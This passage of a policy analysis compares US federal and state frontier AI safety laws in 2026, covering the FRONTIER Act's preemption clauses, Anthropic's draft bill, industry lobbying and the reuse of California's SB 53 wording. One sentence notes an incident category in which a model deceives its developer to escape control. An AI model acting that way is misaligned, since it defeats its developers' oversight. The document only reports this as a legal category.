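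Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed some of the changes since June but objected that preemption would start at once, while the market for licensed assessors would take years to set up (ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). The bill's text supports part of this objection. Developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish a federal safety framework, and the sponsors read the bill as barring California from enforcing its own framework rules in the meantime. ARI also criticised the lack of an end date and of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations.

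### Floor preemption and the Illinois audits

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a new summary that changed the clause to floor preemption, under which federal law overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Illinois audit duty is an example of what would change. The FRONTIER Act contains a yearly compliance audit very similar to the one Illinois will require from 2028, with the same ban on financial interests between developer and auditor. The table compares the Illinois law with two hypothetical versions, assuming courts accept the sponsors' reading of "new".

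| Illinois rule | Under Section 9(b) as introduced | Under floor preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every year, as enacted | Illinois can't enforce it; its attorney general can help enforce the federal audit | Unclear, since the two duties are nearly equal |
| Audit twice a year | Illinois can't enforce it | Illinois keeps it |
| Audit every two years | Illinois can't enforce it | The yearly federal audit replaces it |

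States with stricter rules than Congress would lose the most under the July text. If the federal rules were instead a minimum that states could exceed, those states would lose nothing, and developers in states with weak rules or none would have to meet the federal minimum.

The first row is the hardest for lawyers because neither test is plainly more protective. Illinois covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The federal audit would cover those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Each test could cover a company that the other misses. Trahan would need to say whether a court or an agency makes the comparison, and whether it compares whole laws or single duties. If the answer is vague, developers could spend years in court over which rules apply.

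Democrats had won both houses of Congress two weeks before Trahan's announcement, so she could risk losing Republican votes in the House. Politico reported that she may advance the bill without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The election explains the timing well, but consumer groups had been asking for a floor since 2025, and the summer's hacking incidents had strengthened the case for stricter rules. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when developers use AI to build new AI with little human involvement.

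### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico revealed Anthropic's draft federal bill on 16 October. The draft put into legal language a policy framework that the company had published in June. The framework would cover developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

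Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review them regularly and tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model but couldn't halt it on its own, and no other federal agency could suspend a model at all.

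The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The FRONTIER Act covers the same three areas, so if the draft preempts more, as Mowshowitz argued, the difference must lie in its wording or exceptions.

Ketan Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad". Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could block a model only if it threatened harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. The attack on Hugging Face would not have met that threshold. But the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, so this criticism applies to nearly every frontier safety law and not especially to Anthropic's bill.

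A bigger difference is that Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to a judge before stopping a model, as the company also proposed in California. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act first, and courts could generally review the order only after it became final. Anthropic's preference may stem from Washington's action against its most advanced models in June, which kept them suspended for nearly three weeks, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Mowshowitz reports that Charlie Bullock, the AI law researcher who gave the draft qualified praise, also found its rule-making powers much weaker than FRONTIER's but its rules on evaluators' access to information better.

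The backlash was partly about trust. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", and its allies didn't think this draft was strong enough to justify giving that up. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that some members of Congress would not support a safety law unless it also limited regulation. He added that the draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and common-law liability to the states. According to Mowshowitz, Cimino also said the company would reconsider the harm threshold and look for ways to stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators.

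Cimino's reasoning was sound for a Republican Congress, which Anthropic probably expected when it began drafting. The argument became weaker on 3 November, because a Democratic majority could pass a House bill without offering Republicans a ceiling on state law. Republicans still have a say through the Senate's 60-vote rule and the need for Trump's signature.

### OpenAI's federal proposals

OpenAI has been less specific about federal law. Bullock credited Anthropic with proposing an actual bill, which he said was more than other frontier developers had done. Since the moratorium failed, OpenAI's clearest request has been for the federal law that reverse federalism is meant to lead to. That law would adopt the duties states already share and leave testing of the most advanced models to the federal government.

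In September, Sam Altman joined the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia in signing an accord with Trump. It left room for later regulation but relied mostly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord committed the companies to less than the Illinois law already did, so Altman's signature is weak evidence of which binding rules OpenAI would accept.

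Floor preemption would give OpenAI the national standard it wants, but Massachusetts could still require the frequent outside evaluations the company opposes, and other states could then adopt the same requirement.

### The case for one national rule

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. He attributed about $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

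More than 90% of the benefit depends on how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity, and Wagener used CCIA's assumptions for both. If state laws slowed adoption half as much as he assumed, the extra tax revenue would fall to roughly $280 billion. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and very few of these concerned frontier safety. The estimate therefore doesn't measure what Congress would gain by overriding SB 53 and its two successors, which is mainly what Section 9(b) would do.

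Companies have better evidence of conflicting requirements in other areas of law. Schruers told a panel in Washington on 1 December that some states require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. A company facing both demands may struggle to obey either. But the FRONTIER Act wouldn't solve this problem, because it would leave state child protection laws in place. The three frontier laws have different deadlines and paperwork, but a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest.

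Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics told Reason that a patchwork of state laws would impose large costs without protecting consumers. Reason added that big companies can afford lawyers for each state while start-ups can't. This argument is much stronger for rules that apply to every company using AI than for laws whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue.

The industry has also had trouble stopping laws one state at a time. CCIA opposed Connecticut's broad AI bill, SB 5, at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it. Whatever its effect on the economy, preemption would let a trade association win once in Congress instead of fighting bills in 50 state capitals.

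### The case for state powers

Defenders of state AI laws point out that Congress hasn't passed any of its own. Butler argued that states could test rules for new risks while federal lawmakers debated, and that there was no evidence AI companies couldn't comply with those rules. The FRONTIER Act partly supports his argument, since its sponsors took most of its basic duties from laws that states had already enacted.

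They also argue that states can react faster. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the December panel. He was criticising the time limit in the June draft, but his objection applies more strongly to the July bill. Its preemption has no end date, so Congress would have to pass another law to give the states their powers back.

States' speed can also be a weakness, because they can legislate before they have the expertise to judge a frontier model. They also can't see classified evidence about weapons. Fiefia said at the panel that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Taken literally, this would leave much of what his own bill covers to Congress. He evidently sees state safety laws as necessary until Congress acts.

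### What each side would trade

| Who | What they want in a federal law | What they would do with state powers |
|---|---|---|
| White House | A light national standard and no new AI regulator | Override laws it considers burdensome; keep general laws and child protection |
| CCIA | One approach for all 50 states, with audits based on agreed standards | Has not said whether it would accept a floor |
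| OpenAI | The duties states already share, plus federal testing | Let states act until Congress does |
| Anthropic | Testing, disclosure, outside evaluation and halts ordered by a judge | Override disclosure, audit and incident rules; keep liability and whistleblower laws |
| ARI | A working audit system and a channel for whistleblowers | Opposes immediate and permanent preemption |
| EPIC | Protections that match the strongest state laws | Override only state rules that conflict directly with federal ones |

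The parties are closer on developers' duties than on preemption. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September that disclosure and third-party audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Schruers didn't reject audits at the December panel, but said legislators first had to decide what an audit would measure. He suggested using the work of international standards bodies. He also said preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective.

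Butler's position leaves some room for a deal. If Congress matched the strongest state law, companies would in practice have one set of duties, at least until a state went further. But companies most want to stop states from going further. A federal floor would raise standards everywhere and still let states add to them, so companies would take on new federal duties and get little of the certainty they had asked for. A federal ceiling is a problem for safety groups because even a strong one could be out of date within a few years, and states could not go beyond it.

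A deal doesn't look close. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December, but Trahan is now rewriting the bill without his agreement. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and AP reported on 4 December that Democrats will have a hard time even after they take control of Congress. Fiefia and Butler told the December panel that they didn't expect a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers doubted that anything Congress passed would be comprehensive. Utah's legislature will probably take up Fiefia's bill again before Congress votes on Trahan's.

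## Whether influence has moved between Washington and the states

Supporters of preemption wanted to move decisions about AI from state capitals to Washington. Political scientists call this venue shopping, in which a group that is losing in one venue takes its issue to another where it expects a better result. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the idea in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They argued that a small circle of officials and interest groups can control a policy for years, as long as they all see the issue the same way. Outsiders break that control by describing the issue differently and taking it to officials who find the new description persuasive. Opponents of American nuclear power, for example, presented it as a danger instead of a source of cheap energy, and took their case to courts, state regulators and new congressional committees.

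Both sides of the AI debate have taken their case to whichever part of government seemed more likely to help them. Supporters of the moratorium turned to the president after the Senate dropped it. The American Innovators Network lost in New York's legislature and then lobbied the governor. Safety groups that expected little from Congress went to the states, and in Republican states they talked more about children.

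A group can start a campaign in one venue without ending one in another. The claim that influence has "moved to the states" could mean that lobbyists put more of their effort there, that states now make the binding rules, or that state legislators write the text that becomes law. The evidence is different for each of these meanings.

### Where lobbyists put their effort

Federal lobbying on AI is still growing. Outside firms earned a record $37.2 million from it in the last quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). State laws were part of the reason, since Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) calls preemption a dominant subject of that year's lobbying. Data centres were another. Public Citizen found that the number of federal lobbyists working on data centres grew by 500% in three years, about three times as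 fast as the number working on AI in general.

Spending in the states is much harder to measure. These are some of the few cases where figures exist for the same organisation at both levels:

| Organisation | In California | In Washington | Why the figures don't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $200,000 linked to SB 53 | $3.1 million in 2025 | The California figure may include other bills |
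| Meta | Nearly $30 million in 2025 | $26.1 million in 2025 | $20 million of the California figure went to an election committee |
| TechNet | About $200,000 in the first half of 2025 | $570,000 in the first quarter of 2025 | The periods differ |

Meta's California total comes from Pasadena Now, which also reports that the technology industry spent $39 million on politics in the state, making it a top spender alongside oil and gas. Excluding election money, Meta spent less than $10 million in California, well under half its federal lobbying spending. None of these amounts is for frontier safety bills alone.

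The table compares state and federal spending at one time, but identifying a shift between them would require figures for several years. Anthropic spent about two and a half times as much on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same period a year earlier, and OpenAI spent nearly 80% more. Washington's share of their lobbying spending rose unless their state spending grew even faster. Faster growth in the states is quite possible because both companies started from almost nothing there, but the public figures don't show whether it happened.

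Each state keeps its own lobbying records, with its own definitions and reporting periods. Companies that hire lobbyists report every quarter in California but twice a year in New York, where the records also cover lobbying of city governments. Some states don't require clients to disclose what they pay lobbyists. Adding up the published amounts would therefore leave out some states and count different activities in others.

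Registrations are easier to compare because every state requires lobbyists to register. A researcher could count the states where each company had a registered lobbyist every January since 2023. The count would show how widely companies lobby, but not how intensively. The known cases suggest that state lobbying is increasing. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in 2024, and Anthropic registered in New York in 2025. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government reported that the industry was preparing for a bigger presence in Albany in the 2026 session.

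Some spending in the states is also meant to influence Congress. In June 2026, ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Representative Lori Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws, according to Roll Call (2026). Federal lobbying reports can leave out such advertisements, so the usual comparison of federal and state lobbying may miss this campaign.

TechNet is the organisation most likely to have moved its effort from Washington to the states. It cut its quarterly federal lobbying spending by about a third between early 2025 and early 2026. It lobbies in many state capitals, so it may have spent the savings there, or simply cut its budget. Anthropic and OpenAI have added state work without reducing their work in Washington.

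### Who makes binding rules

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI safety law, while Congress has enacted none. Saxena reports that the House Science Committee approved eleven bills from Obernolte and Trahan's AI package in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The package's main safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, was in a different committee. Representative Sam Liccardo said, "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet."

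Frontier laws are a tiny part of state legislation on AI. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and about one in nine became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. The November count came before Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, so the only frontier safety law it could have included was California's SB 53, which would be less than 1% of the enacted bills. California's legislature alone has considered more than 50 bills to regulate AI since December 2024, according to Pasadena Now. Most of the thousand state bills that companies complain about cover chatbots, hiring, deepfakes and other uses of AI.

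A count of statutes also leaves out actions by the president and federal agencies. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 didn't require a new law from Congress, and no state has yet stopped a company from offering a frontier model. Also in June, the White House created a process for developers to show the government their models before release. CSIS reports that officials had considered a form of pre-release review, but the final order made participation voluntary.

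So the states have made the lasting rules, while the federal executive has taken the most forceful single action. Companies can plan for a statute, but the executive can issue an order without warning, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep lobbyists in Washington whatever the states do.

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would limit such orders by making the bill's emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill about six weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, so they may have had that case in mind.

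### State wording in federal bills

Influence has moved furthest in the drafting of laws. The FRONTIER Act borrows heavily from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Both define a safety framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Both define a frontier developer by reference to "technical specifications" in another clause, an unusual phrase for a number. Two teams of drafters are unlikely to have chosen the same words independently.

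| Provision | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Other origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same | President Biden's 2023 order on AI |
| Safety framework | Company describes its approach to ten topics | Nine topics, nearly all the same; a federal official sets minimum requirements | Companies' voluntary frameworks |
| Weapons help that counts as a catastrophic risk | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Any help that isn't publicly available; adds cyber weapons | – |
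| Safety incidents | Four kinds; theft of model weights and loss of control count only if someone is hurt | Same four kinds, without that condition | Earlier drafts of SB 53, for theft |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | New York and Illinois |
| False statements | Company can't materially mislead anyone about catastrophic risk | Company can't knowingly make inaccurate statements in its model reports | – |
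| Yearly compliance audit | None | Required | Illinois |
| Licensed outside assessors | None | Required for the largest developers | An early version of a Virginia bill |

The computing threshold started in Washington. Biden's order used 10^26 operations as a reporting threshold, and California's legislators adopted the number. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold remained in state law and later appeared in the federal bill. California added a rule that developers must count computing used for later fine-tuning toward the threshold, and the bill repeats it almost word for word.

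Companies published frameworks voluntarily before California required them to, and California left the standards largely to the companies. The FRONTIER Act would require a new Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment. A company could then break federal law by publishing a framework that was too weak, even if it followed that framework.

The incident rules changed between the June discussion draft and the July bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft left out one of California's incident categories, in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. The draft also didn't require the harm in a catastrophe to come from a single incident. The July bill restored the category and the single-incident requirement, which brought it closer to California's SB 53. But it moved away from SB 53 on reporting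 deadlines, replacing the June draft's 15 days with the 72 hours that New York and Illinois require.

Legislators can also reuse wording from bills that never became law in their original form. Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have licensed independent organisations to verify AI systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Virginia's legislature reduced the bill to a study before enacting it, but the federal bill contains a full licensing system. Similarly, Sarah Lightner, a Republican legislator in Michigan, proposed yearly outside audits in June 2025, about a year before Illinois passed its audit law.

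Federal drafters also weakened some of what they borrowed. California bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them, so a blog post or an interview could break the law. The FRONTIER Act would ban only statements that developers know to be inaccurate, and only in the reports they publish with their models. The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them, even though California's legislators had foreseen risks from smaller companies' models.

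*The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) reported that state legislators hoped their bills would become national standards if Congress did nothing. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Some of the law's natural supporters were less enthusiastic about copying it in Washington. In November 2025, two months after the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* argued that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. If Congress copied the law and barred states from going further, known as ceiling preemption, one state's modest first step could become the strictest rule allowed in any state.

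Where a clause came from also doesn't show who influenced it. Companies helped narrow SB 53, so a federal bill that copies it can extend the concessions they won to the whole country, although Congress's drafters reversed the one on stolen model weights. CSIS attributes the similarities among frontier AI rules to the same companies, researchers and nonprofits working on all of them at once. For example, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the report of Newsom's expert panel and helped lead work on Europe's code of practice. If the same people advise Sacramento, Washington and Brussels, similar wording may show their influence more than California's.

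### The data privacy precedent

Lehane modelled reverse federalism on state data privacy laws. California enacted the first broad one in 2018. Virginia followed in 2021 with a law that companies found less burdensome, and most of the roughly twenty states that now have such laws used a structure similar to Virginia's. Congress has still not passed a general privacy law.

Drawing on interviews and internal Amazon documents, Reuters reported in 2021 that Virginia had based its privacy law on a bill Amazon drafted, and that an Amazon lobbyist had given the text to the senator who sponsored it. In 2024 EPIC and the consumer group U.S. PIRG graded 14 state privacy laws, gave nearly half of them an F, and blamed industry lobbying for the weak laws. Both groups campaign for stricter laws, so their grades reflect their own priorities.

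Like the spread of state privacy laws, OpenAI's plan relies on states copying a text that companies can accept. State officials enforce the frontier laws, as they do most of the privacy laws, and members of the public can't sue over a company's failure to follow its safety framework. (Whistleblowers can sue in California.) In both cases, the threat of a stricter law also helps the milder one, because legislators can present the milder one as a reasonable compromise.

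But the industry is more divided on frontier AI. Anthropic and organised safety groups want each new state law to add duties. Less than a year after California enacted SB 53, Illinois added audits to its disclosure rules, and Massachusetts may add outside evaluations. Most privacy laws that followed Virginia's stayed much closer to it. Lehane can't count on the next state to copy the last one while a leading developer lobbies that state to go further.

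The number of states also matters less for frontier AI than for privacy. A privacy law protects the residents of one state, and people elsewhere gain little unless companies choose to extend the same rights to them. But once California makes a company publish its safety framework, anyone in the country can read it, so a second state that passes the same law gains a local enforcer but very little new information. One strict state could also set the standard for everyone. If Massachusetts required testing, a developer would have to comply even if thirty other states copied SB 53, and the model it tested would be the same one it sells in Texas.

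Privacy also shows how state laws can obstruct a federal one. In July 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53 to 2 for a bipartisan privacy bill that would have overridden most state privacy laws. Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House and a Californian, objected that it protected people less than California's law did, and the bill never reached a floor vote. In April 2026, Axios reported that House Republicans had introduced new privacy bills and planned to work on AI next.

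The FRONTIER Act is now before the same committee and faces a similar objection. Trahan's change to floor preemption would remove that objection, since California could keep any stricter rules. But some Republicans and companies may then see less reason to support the bill, so it could fail for preempting too little. The privacy precedent is therefore mixed for Lehane. It shows that an industry can spread friendly state laws without Congress, but that these laws may never lead to the federal law OpenAI says it wants.

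### Three explanations, and what 2027 could show

Companies and safety groups may have moved their effort to the states because Congress is deadlocked. Politico described OpenAI as spending more and more of its time on state legislatures, and the company has hired regional staff for this work. The main evidence against this explanation is that federal lobbying has grown. Axios reported that Anthropic's federal lobbyists were working on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards in the second quarter of 2026, and states can't decide export controls.

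Alternatively, effort may have grown at both levels because work at one level makes work at the other more valuable. Each state law a company dislikes gives it more to gain from Congress overriding state law, and so more reason to lobby in Washington. The threat of preemption gives safety groups a reason to pass state laws quickly, before Congress can block them or while a strong state law can still win them better terms in a federal deal. The importance of preemption in federal lobbying in 2025 and ARI's campaign in Massachusetts both fit this explanation well.

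Alternatively, lobbying in the states may mainly be a way to shape a federal law. Lehane has said he would prefer a federal law, and Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project sees state laws as leverage in Congress. The shared wording of SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act supports this view, but it doesn't show that most people lobbying in the states had Congress in mind. Parents' groups and unions wanted protection in their own states, and New York's sponsors settled for a law they could pass.

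The current evidence fits growth at both levels best, though the missing state figures leave room for a faster shift towards the states. The explanations make different predictions for 2027:

| Explanation | Lobbying in 2027 | Legislation in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort has moved to the states | Companies' federal spending levels off or falls while they register in more states | Companies negotiate new state laws and put little work into a federal bill |
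| Each level makes the other more valuable | State and federal lobbying rise together, especially when a preemption bill advances | States hurry to pass laws before Congress acts |
| States are a means to a federal law | Companies and groups concentrate on large states and the home states of important members of Congress | State bills copy the text that sponsors want in Congress; state lobbying on safety drops once a federal law passes |

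The 2026 elections will make these predictions harder to test. Democrats now hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and won full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. They will also have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More bills are therefore likely at both levels whatever companies and safety groups do, and lobbying will increase with them. Researchers could reduce this problem by separately studying states where party control did not change. They should also compare the first quarter of 2027 with the first quarter of 2026, because many state legislatures do most of their work early in the year.

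Trahan's rewritten bill offers a clearer test. Ceiling preemption would let companies settle the main frontier safety rules in Congress, so they would have less reason to lobby the states on them afterwards. Under a federal floor, their state lobbying on frontier safety should still fall if they mainly use the states to shape federal law. It should continue or grow if state and federal laws raise each other's value, because every state could still add to the federal minimum.
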